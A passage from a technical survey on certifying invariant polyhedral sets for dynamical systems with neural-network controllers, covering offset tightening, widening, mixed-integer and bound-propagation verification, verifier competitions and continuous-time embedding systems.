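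In *Controller Synthesis for Robust Invariance of Polynomial Dynamical Systems using Linear Programming* (2011), the same two researchers add bounded disturbances and solve for a polynomial controller along with the polyhedron. One linear program picks the controller's coefficients for the current polyhedron. A second moves the facets so that the polyhedron still contains the initial states and stays inside the safe region. For a model of a jet engine, they found a 24-sided invariant polygon with a linear controller and disturbances up to 0.02. With a higher-degree controller, they found an eight-sided one that tolerated disturbances up to 0.025. Choosing a more flexible controller can therefore make up for a coarser template, but this doesn't help someone who must certify an existing network without changing it.

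The search can get stuck at a polyhedron that is not invariant and that no small change would improve. Ben Sassi, Girard and Sankaranarayanan report such a case in *Iterative Computation of Polyhedral Invariants Sets for Polynomial Dynamical Systems*, where they started from an octagon for the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time. They replaced the working box with the smallest box around the resulting polygon and started again, which produced an invariant set, though a smaller one.

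Shrinking the working box helps because it tightens the blossoming bound. For example, blossoming replaces x² with a product of two independent copies of x, so the lower bound on [−r, r] is −r² even though x² is never negative. In one of Ben Sassi and Girard's tests, a quartic on [−5, 5] had a true minimum of −7.5 and a computed bound of −837.5. So when the method gets stuck, this may be due more to a loose bound than to the system itself.

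The sensitivity argument carries over to a neural loop in discrete time. Enclose the network's behaviour over the whole safe region in linear inequalities, for instance by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Maximising c_i·x⁺ under these inequalities and Cx ≤ b is a linear program. Its value Φ̂_i(b) is an upper bound on Φ_i(b), and it comes with non-negative multipliers λ_i for the template rows. As long as the new polyhedron stays inside the safe region,

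Φ_i(b + α) ≤ Φ̂_i(b) + λ_i·α.

It is therefore enough to find α with Φ̂_i(b) + λ_i·α ≤ b_i + α_i for every i, which is again a linear program. The enclosure is the weak point because lines that are valid over the whole safe region can be very loose, so it makes sense to recompute them after each move.

### Growing from the initial states

A search can also start from the offsets b_I of the initial states and repeatedly raise them to max(b, Φ(b)). This iteration may never reach an invariant, as the one-dimensional loop showed, so the search needs widening, which in its basic form makes offsets jump to infinity. In *Invariant Generation through Strategy Iteration in Succinctly Represented Control Flow Graphs*, Gawlitza and Monniaux (2012) mention widening with thresholds, which limits how far each jump goes, but they call it brittle because it can fail on more complex programs.

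For a neural loop, the thresholds could be multiples of some step size. In the one-neuron loop, for example, we can start from the square of half-width 1 and round every growing offset up to the next multiple of ½. In the first round, x₂ can reach 1.83, so its upper limit becomes 2. The upper limit of x₁ rises to 1.5 in the second round and to 2 in the third, when the lower limit of x₂ also drops to −1.5. In the fourth round, the lower limit of x₁ drops to −1.5 as well. The resulting box, from −1.5 to 2 in both variables, passes the test. It is the smallest invariant box, and plain ascent would have approached it without reaching it.

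The search landed exactly on the least box only because of the step size, but the method does have a guarantee. Let a be any invariant offset vector on the grid of thresholds with a ≥ b. Then Φ(b) ≤ Φ(a) ≤ a, and rounding Φ(b) up to the grid cannot take it past a. If Φ is exact, the search therefore never overshoots an invariant polyhedron with offsets on the grid. It either finds the smallest such polyhedron or pushes an offset beyond the safe region, in which case no such polyhedron lies within the safe region. The search must end because only finitely many thresholds lie below the safe region's offsets.

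Once a polyhedron passes the invariance check, ordinary tightening can recover any precision lost to rounding. Widening has also been used in control theory. Berger, Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2024) use a standard widening operator to make their search for invariants of polynomial differential equations end after finitely many steps, though their systems have no neural controller.

### Solving for the offsets directly

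All these searches adjust a candidate until it passes. Sometimes one can instead treat the test as a set of constraints and solve them for b. For the one-neuron loop, the constraints are the four inequalities from the previous section, such as u₂ ≥ l₁/3 + 1½. Also requiring that no offset exceeds 2.1 gives a linear program with four unknowns. One solution is the box from −1.6 to 2.1 in both variables.

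Linear programming is not enough when the multipliers are also unknown. For x⁺ = Ax + w, the matrix certificate for linear loops becomes HC = CA and Hb + d ≤ b, where d holds the disturbance terms d_i. The multipliers H and offsets b are both unknown, so the product Hb makes the constraints bilinear. *Template Polyhedra and Bilinear Optimization*, by Gronski, Ben Sassi and colleagues, studies template polyhedra in this form. Policy iteration, a standard method, alternates between fixing H to solve a linear program for the smallest b and fixing b to solve for the best H. The previous solution stays feasible at each step, so the offsets never get worse if the starting polyhedron is invariant. However, the method can stop before it reaches the least invariant.

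Kapur and colleagues solve for template parameters in continuous time. For polynomial systems they use quantifier elimination, an exact algebraic procedure that finds an invariant of the chosen shape whenever one exists but requires a lot of computation. For linear systems with template polyhedra they use bilinear constraints instead. Numerical solvers handle these much more easily but may fail to find an invariant that exists.

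Strategy iteration finds the smallest template set that passes the one-step test, but this set can be larger than the smallest template set containing all reachable states. Gawlitza and Monniaux give the example of a counter that starts at 0 and rises by 2 while it is below 10. The counter never exceeds 10, but the smallest invariant interval is [0, 11], because any interval containing 0 and 10 also contains 9, which the program would send to 11.

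They also show that the underlying decision problem stays just as hard with one loop, one variable and one offset, so the difficulty comes mainly from the branching inside the loop rather than from the template. Karpenkov, Monniaux and Wendler (2015) developed a more scalable version called local policy iteration, which accepts any linear template, including intervals and octagons. They designed it to analyse ordinary code.

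### What researchers have run on neural loops

No published work up to December 2026 appears to search for a first invariant polyhedron for a discrete-time neural loop by adjusting the offsets of a fixed template, or to repeatedly shrink an invariant polyhedron once one is found, though several papers do something similar.

Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, carried out the test. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons to imitate model predictive control, a method that solves an optimisation problem at every time step. The system had two state variables, each limited to between −5 and 5. Their candidate was a ten-sided polygon computed from that optimisation problem. They then solved one mixed-integer linear program per facet to find how far the next states extend in that facet's direction.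 The resulting polygon lay strictly inside the candidate, so the candidate was invariant. The optimal values of those programs are exactly Φ(b), so they already had the offsets of a tighter invariant polygon, but they did not iterate. They also wrote the same programs for six steps and showed that every trajectory from the polygon ends up in a region where the controller drives the state to equilibrium.

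This way of getting a candidate deserves wider use. A network trained to imitate another controller will often keep roughly the same sets invariant, and if that controller uses model predictive control, standard software can compute those sets. The method doesn't help with a network trained by trial and error, because there is no original controller to start from.

*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) uses the same kind of computation, with facet directions chosen in advance and one mixed-integer program per row. It uses the result to bound the states reachable after a given number of steps, not to find an invariant set.

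Song and colleagues take the controller as given and search for coordinates in which a fixed cube is invariant. They train an invertible neural network to map the state to these coordinates, penalising trajectories that start in the cube and leave a slightly smaller one within about three to five steps. Some starting points are random, and others come from an attack that looks for the worst violations. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the cube maps into itself. If the proof succeeds, the cube corresponds to an invariant set in the original coordinates, usually with curved sides. The method found invariant sets for all 45 of their test systems, while a baseline adapted from a related problem found none.

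This is good evidence that a search can succeed on given neural loops. We can infer little from it about how often a polyhedron with fixed facet directions would have been enough, because neither method in the comparison adjusted the offsets of such a polyhedron. Song and colleagues also point out that the earlier parallelotope test by Harapanahalli and colleagues gives no way to choose the next candidate when one fails.

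*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) considers discrete-time dynamics given by a ReLU network. It takes its candidate set from a second neural network, trained so that the sign of its output separates safe states from unsafe ones, and looks for an invariant subset of the region classified as safe. The second network determines the shape of the set, so the method uses no template.

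Another approach is to keep the set fixed and train the controller to make it invariant. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) does this for polytopes in continuous time. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) does it for a non-convex set in discrete time, where training took 625 iterations on a system with simple dynamics. The set must still be chosen well, because some sets are not invariant under any controller. The 2025 paper says it is unclear how to construct a suitable set when the dynamics are learned or general.

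## How is one tightening step computed when the controller is a neural network?

A tightening step needs the same m maximisations as the invariance test, one per template row. These are independent, so they can run in parallel. They can also run in sequence, each using the offsets already lowered, because lowering even one offset to a valid bound keeps the polyhedron invariant. The network makes each maximisation non-convex. A solver can either treat the network exactly or replace it with a simpler approximation that bounds its output.

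### The exact maximum as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) maximises a linear quantity under linear inequalities, where some variables may only be 0 or 1. To fit a ReLU into this form, we need limits on its input. Write a for the input, y for the output, and suppose L ≤ a ≤ U with L < 0 < U. Then y = max(0, a) holds exactly when some t in {0, 1} satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ Ut, y ≤ a − L(1 − t).

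With t = 1 the inequalities force y = a, and with t = 0 they force y = 0. A neuron is always on if L ≥ 0 and always off if U ≤ 0, so it needs no binary variable in either case.

The program for row i then has the state x, the neurons' inputs and outputs, their binary variables, the disturbance w and the next state x⁺ as unknowns. For a network with K hidden layers, weights G_k and biases g_k, it reads:

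- maximise c_i·x⁺
- subject to Cx ≤ b and w in W
- y₀ = x, and a_k = G_k y_{k−1} + g_k for each hidden layer k
- the four inequalities above for every neuron
- x⁺ = Ax + B(G_{K+1} y_K + g_{K+1}) + w.

Its optimal value is Φ_i(b), provided that W is a polyhedron. Otherwise the disturbance's share can be computed separately and added.

Karg and Lucia use a big-M encoding, which replaces every −L and U with a single large constant M. They require M to exceed the largest output of any neuron, but it must also exceed the magnitude of the most negative input. If a neuron's input ranges from −10 to 1 and M is 2, the program excludes every state where the input is below −2 without warning. Its maximum can then fall below Φ_i(b), which would give a false proof. A very large M avoids this error but slows the solver by weakening the bounds it relies on.

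Those bounds come from letting t take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the program into a linear one with a larger feasible set. In the one-neuron loop on the square of half-width 3, the neuron's input ranges from −6 to 6. For the lower facet of x₂, the relaxed program gives 4, at the state (3, −3) with t = ¼. This exceeds the offset 3, so it doesn't show that the facet passes. The solver then branches on t and finds a maximum of 2½ both at t = 0 and at t = 1, so Φ_i(b) = 2½ and the facet passes. For the upper facet, the relaxed program gives 2½ without branching, because maximising x₂⁺ makes the neuron's output as small as the inequalities allow, which is exactly max(0, a). In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron therefore needs its binary variable for at most one of two opposite facets.

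A larger network may need thousands of branches. While it runs, the solver tracks the best value it has found at an actual state and an upper bound over all the branches still open. Φ_i(b) lies between the two. The upper bound can be used as the new offset even if the solver stops early, because overestimates are sound. The best value found is not safe to use, because it may be too low. Solvers usually stop when the two numbers nearly agree and report the lower one, so even the result of a finished solve may be unsafe. If the lower number exceeds b_i, however, the solver has found a state that leaves P(b), and the test has definitely failed.

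The controller that Karg and Lucia certified is a small example. Before verifying their ten-neuron network, they added two ReLUs that clip the command to between −1 and 1. They also changed the last layer slightly so that, near the equilibrium, the network agrees with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard optimal linear controller. The resulting network has 12 neurons, so each of the ten programs in their one-step invariance proof has at most 12 binary variables, or 4,096 on–off patterns. Their six-step convergence check chains six copies of the network, with up to 72 binary variables. The matrix they print for the controlled system rotates the state by one radian per step, so without control the state neither grows nor shrinks, although they call the system a double integrator.

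Mixed-integer programs can also compare a network with a controller that engineers already trust. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute the worst-case difference between the two controllers and give conditions on that difference that guarantee the network's loop is stable. The same idea would work for a template polyhedron P(b). If the loop with the trusted controller maps P(b) into itself with a margin on every facet, and the difference between the controllers never shifts the next state by more than that margin, then the loop with the network also maps P(b) into itself.

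### Affine bounds substituted into the loop

Bound propagation is much faster. A method such as CROWN returns two affine functions with

Λx + λ ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + ψ

for every x in a chosen box. Everett and colleagues substitute these into the dynamics before maximising anything. For row i, they look at the sign of each entry of c_iB. Where it is positive, a larger command pushes the next state outwards, so they use the upper function, and where it is negative they use the lower one. The result is a single affine function of x that bounds c_i·x⁺, and its maximum over P(b) is an ordinary linear program. When P(b) is a box, a formula gives the answer without a solver: the value at the centre plus, for each variable, the half-width times the size of its coefficient.

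The order of these operations matters a great deal. Consider a machine with one state variable that grows by 20 per cent per step without control,

x⁺ = 1.2x + π(x), π(x) = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x).

The two neurons together compute −0.7x, so the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x and halves every interval around zero. On [−1, 1], the largest value of 1.2x is 1.2 and the largest command is 0.7. Adding them gives an upper bound of 1.9 on x⁺, although its true maximum is 0.5. The bound is loose because the two maxima occur at opposite ends, x = 1 and x = −1, so no state attains both. It gets worse as the controller gets stronger. With a gain of 1.2, the loop would reach zero in one step, but maximising the two terms separately would give a bound of 2.4.

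We can instead bound the network first. On [−1, 1], bounding each ReLU by straight lines gives π(x) ≤ 0.35 − 1.05x. This bound is loose at x = 0, where it allows a command of 0.35 but the true command is 0. Substituting it into the dynamics still gives the true maximum, because x⁺ ≤ 0.15x + 0.35 is at most 0.5 on this interval.

Everett and colleagues measured the difference on a double integrator by comparing the area of the computed sets with the area that simulated trajectories covered. Analysing the network and the dynamics separately gave an error of 654,556 and took 0.023 seconds, while the substituted version gave an error of 1,590 and took 0.017 seconds. A tighter relaxation based on semidefinite programming reduced the error to 207 but took 42.6 seconds. These errors build up over several steps of a reachability computation, so they overstate the effect on a single tightening step.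 An invariance test has no such build-up, but it either passes or fails, and a factor of 1.9 on one facet is enough to make it fail.

The relaxed method's running time also grows slowly with network depth. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Everett, Habibi and How (2021) ran it on networks with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each. The time rose from 0.6 to 0.74 seconds, while the semidefinite method took over 800 seconds on the deepest network. They also found that the relaxed method's time grows linearly with the number of facets, as expected, since it solves one linear program per facet.

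How tight the affine bounds are depends on how they are chosen. For the upper facet of x₂ in the one-neuron loop, we need a line below the ReLU. The common rule allows only the slopes 0 and 1, and both give 4½, no better than separate maximisation. A slope of ⅔ is just as valid, and it gives

x₂⁺ ≤ 1½ − x₁/3,

whose maximum over the square is 2½, the exact value. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient ascent. For the lower facet no choice of slope helps, because the looseness comes from the line above the ReLU, which has only one best position.

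### Rewriting the loop as one network

Verifiers for neural networks answer questions about a network's output, and c_i·x⁺ is not quite that, because Ax reaches the next state without passing through the network. Entesari and Fazlyab remove this obstacle in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, using the identity

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Adding 2n neurons to every hidden layer carries the positive and negative parts of the state forward unchanged. A final linear layer with weights [A, −A, B] computes the next state from these parts and the controller's last hidden layer. Multiplying that final layer by c_i gives an ordinary feed-forward network with one output. The maximum of this output over P(b) is Φ_i(b) apart from the disturbance. A verifier can therefore treat the machine and the controller together, so it does not have to add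 two separately computed sets.

The rewriting is exact, but bounds on the rewritten network may be looser, because a verifier that relaxes the added ReLUs loses some of the dependence between Ax and π(x). In the example with the gain of 0.7, relaxing all four neurons gives a bound of 1.7 with the common slopes and 0.95 with the best slopes, while direct substitution gave 0.5. This is easy to fix on a bounded set by subtracting from each state variable its smallest value on P(b), so that the shifted variable is never negative. One neuron per variable then carries it forward, and that neuron is always on, so it needs no relaxation.

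Some newer verifiers do not need the rewriting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN accepts residual connections and general computation graphs, which can include a direct path for Ax.

The shape of P(b) is harder to handle than the direct path. Bound propagation is fast on boxes, but on a general polyhedron each neuron bound requires a linear program, and general polyhedra are also hard to split. Entesari and Fazlyab avoid this by always starting from the initial states, which form a box, and unrolling all the steps since then into one deep network. This works for reachability but not for invariance, where P(b) itself is the input set. For an octagon, one can compute affine bounds over the smallest box around it and then solve the linear program over the octagon. These bounds are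 valid, but they must also hold in the corners of the box that lie outside the octagon. A parallelotope avoids this problem because a linear change of coordinates turns it into a box. The network's first layer can absorb this change, and Entesari and Fazlyab do the same for zonotopes, which are linear images of boxes.

### Machines with nonlinear dynamics

If the machine is nonlinear, c_i·x⁺ contains terms such as a speed times the cosine of an angle, which neither linear nor mixed-integer linear programs accept. The OvertPoly algorithm, by Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, replaces each nonlinear term with piecewise linear bounds:

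1. Break the formula down into functions of one variable, and bound each from above and below with short line segments.
2. Combine these bounds over a common grid of points, following the formula's additions and multiplications, so that each grid point gets a lower and an upper value.
3. Cut the grid into simplices (triangles, for two variables). Over each one, the true function lies between the surfaces through the lower and upper values.
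4. Encode the choice of simplex with binary variables, add the exact encoding of the ReLU network, and solve one MILP for the minimum and one for the maximum of each state variable.

The union of the slabs in step 3 is the polyhedral enclosure. The network is encoded exactly, so all the looseness comes from enclosing the machine's dynamics. OvertPoly computes boxes over a finite horizon and does not test invariance, but a tightening step with a box template would need the same computation as one of its steps.

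Akinwande and colleagues compared it with OVERTVerify, an earlier MILP method, and with CORA, which pushes sets through the loop without integer variables:

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 50 | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 12 s | 111 s | 4.8 s |
| TORA (an actuated cart) | 4 | 300 | 562 s | 984 s | no proof |
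| Unicycle car | 4 | 500 | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | no proof |

OvertPoly's final sets were at most 4 per cent larger than OVERTVerify's on the first three benchmarks and about 60 per cent larger on the last. *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026), the conference version, reports the gain as an order of magnitude. The table shows roughly that gain for cruise control, but only about fourfold for the unicycle and less than twofold for TORA.

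TORA's 562 seconds cover 20 steps, or 28 seconds each. A tightening step may take longer, because the initial box here is only 0.1 wide in each variable. An invariant set would usually be much wider, which leaves more neurons undecided and makes the enclosures coarser. But much of the time was due to that particular network. When Akinwande and colleagues trained a new TORA controller of the same size to imitate model predictive control, the whole computation took two seconds, so the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how long an exact step takes. Computing better limits L and U with CROWN cut the undecided neurons for TORA from 126 to 53, but reduced the time by only 13 per cent.

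### What loose bounds do to the shrinking

A loose bound raises the offsets at which tightening stops, and if it is loose enough, no polyhedron near the true invariant set passes the test at all. The one-dimensional loop with two families of invariant intervals shows both effects. Suppose that a relaxation overestimates every maximum by the same amount e. The intervals that pass then change as follows:

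| Error e | Inner family: half-widths that pass | Outer family: half-widths that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1.25 | 3.5 and above |
| 0.1 | 0.7 to 1.15 | 3.7 and above |
| 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.05 | 3.9 and above |
| 0.3 | none | 4.1 and above |

Tightening stops at the lower end of each range. An error of e raises this end by 2e, because the step map has slope ½ there and carries half of each overestimate into the next step. The upper end of the inner family, where the slope is 2, falls by e. The two ends meet at e = 0.25, and for larger e the inner family no longer exists. The loop is still safe when it starts in [−1, 1] and must avoid |x| ≥ 2, but with e = 0.3 every interval that passes the check contains states with |x| ≥ 2.

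If one step multiplies the half-width by ρ < 1 and adds a constant, an error of e in each step moves the stopping point by e/(1 − ρ), which is 10e for ρ = 0.9 and 100e for ρ = 0.99. Loops with a fast clock are therefore much more sensitive to this error, because the state moves only slightly between ticks, so ρ is close to 1.

In practice, the relaxation error usually shrinks with the set. On [−r, r], the gap between a ReLU and the line that bounds it from above is at most r/2. As the polyhedron shrinks, some neurons stop switching within it and their error disappears, which can speed up further tightening. A neuron that switches at the equilibrium keeps switching however small the set becomes, so its error stays proportional to the size of the set. If this error raises the bound from ρb + d to (ρ + ε)b + d, tightening stops at d/(1 − ρ − ε) instead of d/(1 − ρ). With ρ = ½, an ε of ¼ doubles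 the final size, and with an ε of ½ or more no interval passes the invariance check.

It makes sense, then, to tighten with fast bounds until the offsets stall and then solve the MILP for the facets that matter most.

### Splitting the set

A middle way between the two is to cut P(b) into pieces, bound each piece separately, and take the largest result. Each neuron's input has a smaller range within a piece, so the lines fit better. For the lower facet of x₂ in the one-neuron loop, the affine bound over the whole square is 4. Cutting the square at x₂ = 0 lowers it to 3.1, which still fails. Cutting the lower half again at x₂ = −1½ gives the exact value, 2½, with three pieces.

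For their double integrator, Everett and colleagues split the initial set into 16 cells, which lowered the error from 1,590 to 34 and raised the time from 0.017 to 0.26 seconds. Both the error and the time were lower than those of the semidefinite method without splitting. Entesari and Fazlyab split adaptively. They bound the maximum over each cell from above and below, discard cells that cannot contain the overall maximum, and split the rest until the two bounds nearly meet. Splitting works well when there are few state variables, because the number of cells in a uniform grid grows exponentially with the dimension.

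### Rounding errors

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem for verifiers in general. Many verification algorithms assume real-number arithmetic, while the running network uses finite precision, and its output can depend on the software version and the order of operations. Near the boundary of a property, a verifier's result can therefore differ from the running network's behavior. One of the competing tools, PyRAT, keeps its bounds valid under rounding when it runs on a CPU.

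Tightening makes this worse because it moves the offsets towards a fixed point, Φ(b*) = b*, where the test passes with no margin. Stopping slightly early preserves a margin. In the one-dimensional loop, the interval of half-width 3.6 maps into one of half-width 3.55, leaving a margin of 0.05, which is far larger than the rounding error. The disturbance set W can include the difference between the ideal network and the one that runs.

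### How fast verifiers are in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best public comparison of neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and the 2026 edition had eleven. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound. For smaller networks it switches to a MILP whose limits L and U come from its own bounds. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so building a verifier for polyhedral invariance tests may no longer be a large project.

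Two of the 2026 benchmarks resemble a facet test. One, on neural certificates for control systems, has networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and a time limit of about a minute and a half per question. The other, on the Lyapunov stability of neural controllers, has a network with 275 parameters and six inputs, and a limit of about half a minute. The scoring gives no credit for finishing early, so the ranking shows which tools answer the most questions, not which are fastest. At half a minute per facet, testing all 12 facets of a six-dimensional box would take at most six minutes.

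These tools only decide whether an inequality holds for every input, so finding Φ_i(b) takes a series of checks with different thresholds. Halving the range for an offset ten times narrows it by a factor of about a thousand. A faster method is to check only whether the facet can move in by some useful amount, and leave it in place if the check fails or times out.

The input format was another obstacle until recently. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's old specification language could not express linear arithmetic constraints, which was a problem for any template with slanted facets. Version 2.0, released in 2026, was designed to fix this, but tools still fell back on the old version for constructs they did not support.

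## How does the method work in continuous time, and can a controller be trained to fit a polyhedron?

Engineers often model a machine with a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, w), where ẋ is the velocity of the state and f already includes the network. A trajectory is then a continuous curve, so it can leave a polyhedron only by crossing a facet, and an invariance check needs only the velocities on the facets. In discrete time, the check has to cover every state in the polyhedron, because a state deep inside could jump out in one step.

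### Nagumo's condition

The test that Ben Sassi and Girard use for polynomial systems goes back to a theorem that Nagumo published in 1942. For a polyhedron P(b), it requires that

c_i·f(x, w) ≤ 0 for every facet i, every x in P(b) with c_i·x = b_i, and every w in W.

The left side is the speed at which the state moves outwards through facet i. If each starting state has only one trajectory for a given disturbance, P(b) is invariant exactly when this condition holds. Without uniqueness, trajectories can leave P(b) even when the condition holds. For example, ẋ = 2√|x| has zero velocity at x = 0, but x(t) = t² is a solution that starts there and leaves the set x ≤ 0. ReLU and tanh networks don't cause this problem because their slopes are bounded.

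The condition also assumes that the network updates its command at every instant, whereas a digital controller holds each command until the next tick. For example, if the machine ẋ = u gets the command u = −10x, every interval around zero is invariant under continuous updates. If the controller instead holds each command for a quarter of a second, x⁺ = x − 2.5x = −1.5x, and the state's magnitude grows without limit. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles held commands by bounding the network at each tick and then following the differential equation to the next one, but only over a finite horizon. For a slow digital controller, using the discrete test and enlarging the set as Song and colleagues do is safer.

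### A system that moves the faces of a box

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan turned Nagumo's condition into a computation for neural controllers. Describe a box by its lower limits l_i and upper limits h_i, and let each face move at the most outward velocity found anywhere on it:

- l̇_i = the smallest value of f_i(x, w) over the states of the box with x_i = l_i
- ḣ_i = the largest value of f_i(x, w) over the states of the box with x_i = h_i

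These equations define the embedding system, which has 2n variables. Each box in the original state space corresponds to a single point in the embedding system's state space. The box is invariant if l̇_i ≥ 0 and ḣ_i ≤ 0 for every i. Checking this takes one evaluation of the embedding system at that point, which involves 2n bounds, one per face.

A continuous version of the one-neuron loop shows how this works. Let

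ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁
ẋ₂ = π(x) + w, with |w| ≤ ½ and π(x) = 1 − ReLU(½x₁ + 1½x₂).

The four faces then move according to

l̇₁ = l₂ − l₁
ḣ₁ = h₂ − h₁
l̇₂ = ½ − ReLU(½h₁ + 1½l₂)
ḣ₂ = 1½ − ReLU(½l₁ + 1½h₂).

The last line uses the lower limit l₁ because the network pulls x₂ down least where x₁ is smallest. On the square of half-width 3, the four speeds are 0, 0, ½ and −1½, so the square passes.

With a larger network, the extreme values over a face are as hard to compute as the entries of the step map, and sound bounds are again enough. For nonlinear machines, Harapanahalli and colleagues bound the partial derivatives of the dynamics over the box, which encloses the dynamics in a linear formula with interval coefficients. They then substitute the affine bounds that CROWN returns for the network. If M_x and M_u are the interval coefficients of the state x and the command, and Λ is the slope of the network's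 bounds, the coefficient of x becomes M_x + M_uΛ. The resulting bounds therefore keep the stabilising effect of the feedback, as they do when one substitutes affine bounds into a discrete loop. For a linear machine with a ReLU network, one MILP per face gives the exact speeds, so the sign test fails only on boxes that are not invariant. If the controller receives the state from an imprecise sensor, the network bounds must cover a region widened by the sensor error.

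### Running the embedding system forwards and backwards

Tightening has a direct counterpart in continuous time. The embedding system starts at a box B(0) that passes the sign test, and B(t) is the box at time t.

Monotonicity takes a slightly different form in continuous time. If one box lies inside another and they share part of a face, the inner box's face is contained in the outer box's face, so it moves outward no faster. The embedding system therefore keeps nested boxes nested, because the inner box's face would have to touch the outer box's face before passing it.

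The same argument works if the outer box is a fixed copy of B(0). Whenever a face of B(t) touches that copy, its outward speed is at most that of the same face of B(0), which is at most zero. So B(t) stays inside B(0). Now compare a run from B(0) with one from B(s), which lies inside B(0). After time t they reach B(t) and B(s + t), so B(s + t) lies inside B(t). This means no face ever moves outwards, so every B(t) passes the sign test and is invariant.

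The limits are monotone and bounded, so they converge to a box at which all 2n speeds are zero. Any trajectory that starts in B(0) is inside B(t) at time t, so it approaches this final box, which Harapanahalli and colleagues call attracting.

For the continuous one-neuron loop, with exact speeds, the run goes like this:

| Time | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
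| 1 | −2.82 to 2.65 | −2.5 to 2.20 |
| 2 | −2.43 to 2.26 | −2 to 1.94 |
| 4 | −1.49 to 1.79 | −1 to 1.60 |
| Limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Setting the four speeds to zero gives the limit, l₁ = l₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1. The discrete version ended at a much larger box, from −1.5 to 2, partly because its state moves for a full time step before the controller can respond.

Running the embedding system backwards reverses the motion of the faces, so the box grows. The theorem gives no guarantee in this direction, so each larger box has to pass the sign test again. For example, the loop with two families of invariant intervals has the continuous counterpart ẋ = f(x) − x + w, with the same f and |w| ≤ 0.25. The intervals [−b, b] that pass the test are the same as before, with b between 0.5 and 1.25 or at least 3.5. A backward run from b = 1 grows towards 1.25 but never exceeds it, while one from b = 4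 grows without limit. A backward run thus stays within the family that contains the starting interval. It also extends the guarantee of convergence to the larger box, because the forward run from that box passes through the original one and ends at the same limit.

The approach predates its use on neural controllers. In *Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems*, Abate and Coogan (2020) used equilibria of an embedding system to find invariant and attracting sets for systems whose velocities split into an increasing and a decreasing part. They also found different invariant sets by building the embedding from the time-reversed system. Earlier methods of this kind required the bounds to become exact when the box shrinks to a point, and Harapanahalli and colleagues removed that requirement. A method for neural loops cannot require exactness because CROWN's lines for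 a whole region leave a gap even at a single state.

### A test with eight state variables

Harapanahalli and colleagues tried this on two vehicles moving in a plane, one following the other. Each vehicle has two position and two velocity variables, so the system has eight state variables. The leader is steered by a neural network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and two outputs. The network was trained on 5.7 million examples from a model predictive controller that drives to the origin while avoiding four round obstacles. The follower uses a linear rule based on the differences in position and velocity between the two vehicles. Each vehicle's acceleration saturates and is subject to a disturbance of up to 0.005.

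They simulated the loop until it settled, linearised it there using CROWN's slope for the network, and took the Jordan decomposition of the resulting matrix. The decomposition gives a change of coordinates that separates the linear motion into independent parts as far as possible. All eight eigenvalues were real and negative, between −6 and about −0.93, so each new coordinate of the linearised loop decays on its own. They then looked for a box in the new coordinates, which is a parallelotope in the original ones.

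Their first parallelotope passed the sign test, which took 0.38 seconds. They then ran the embedding system forwards for 90 steps of 0.1 time units, and backwards in steps of 0.05 until the test failed. This gave 93 nested invariant parallelotopes in 40.28 seconds. The starting set and the forward steps account for 91 of these, so the backward run can have added only about two. The first guess was evidently already close to the largest set these bounds could certify.

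At each forward step they recomputed the network bounds over the current, smaller set, which can break the theorem's assumption of monotone bounds. This does not invalidate the certificates, because each simulation step computes all the face speeds anyway, and one can check each set by the signs of its own face speeds.

The sets are small. In the first, the leader's position and velocity stay within 0.06 of their resting values and the follower's position within 0.25. The nearest obstacle is about 3.4 units from the origin. The proof therefore applies after the vehicles arrive and doesn't cover the drive past the obstacles. A finite-time reachability proof could cover the drive, and if it shows that every trajectory enters the invariant set, the two proofs together cover all time.

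### Why a box cannot trap a machine driven by force

The change of coordinates was more than a convenience. Consider a mass that moves along a line, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and applied force u:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u.

For a bounded box to be invariant, the position must not increase on its right face, x₁ = h₁, so every velocity in the box must satisfy x₂ ≤ 0. The position must not decrease on its left face, x₁ = l₁, so every velocity must also satisfy x₂ ≥ 0. The box can therefore contain only zero velocity, which makes it a flat line segment. These conditions don't involve the force u, so no controller can make a bounded box with a non-empty interior invariant. The same thing happens in many mechanical systems, because a motor changes velocity directly and position only through velocity.

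Slanted facets solve the problem. Let the controller be u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, which a ReLU network can compute exactly, and take the hexagon

|x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1.

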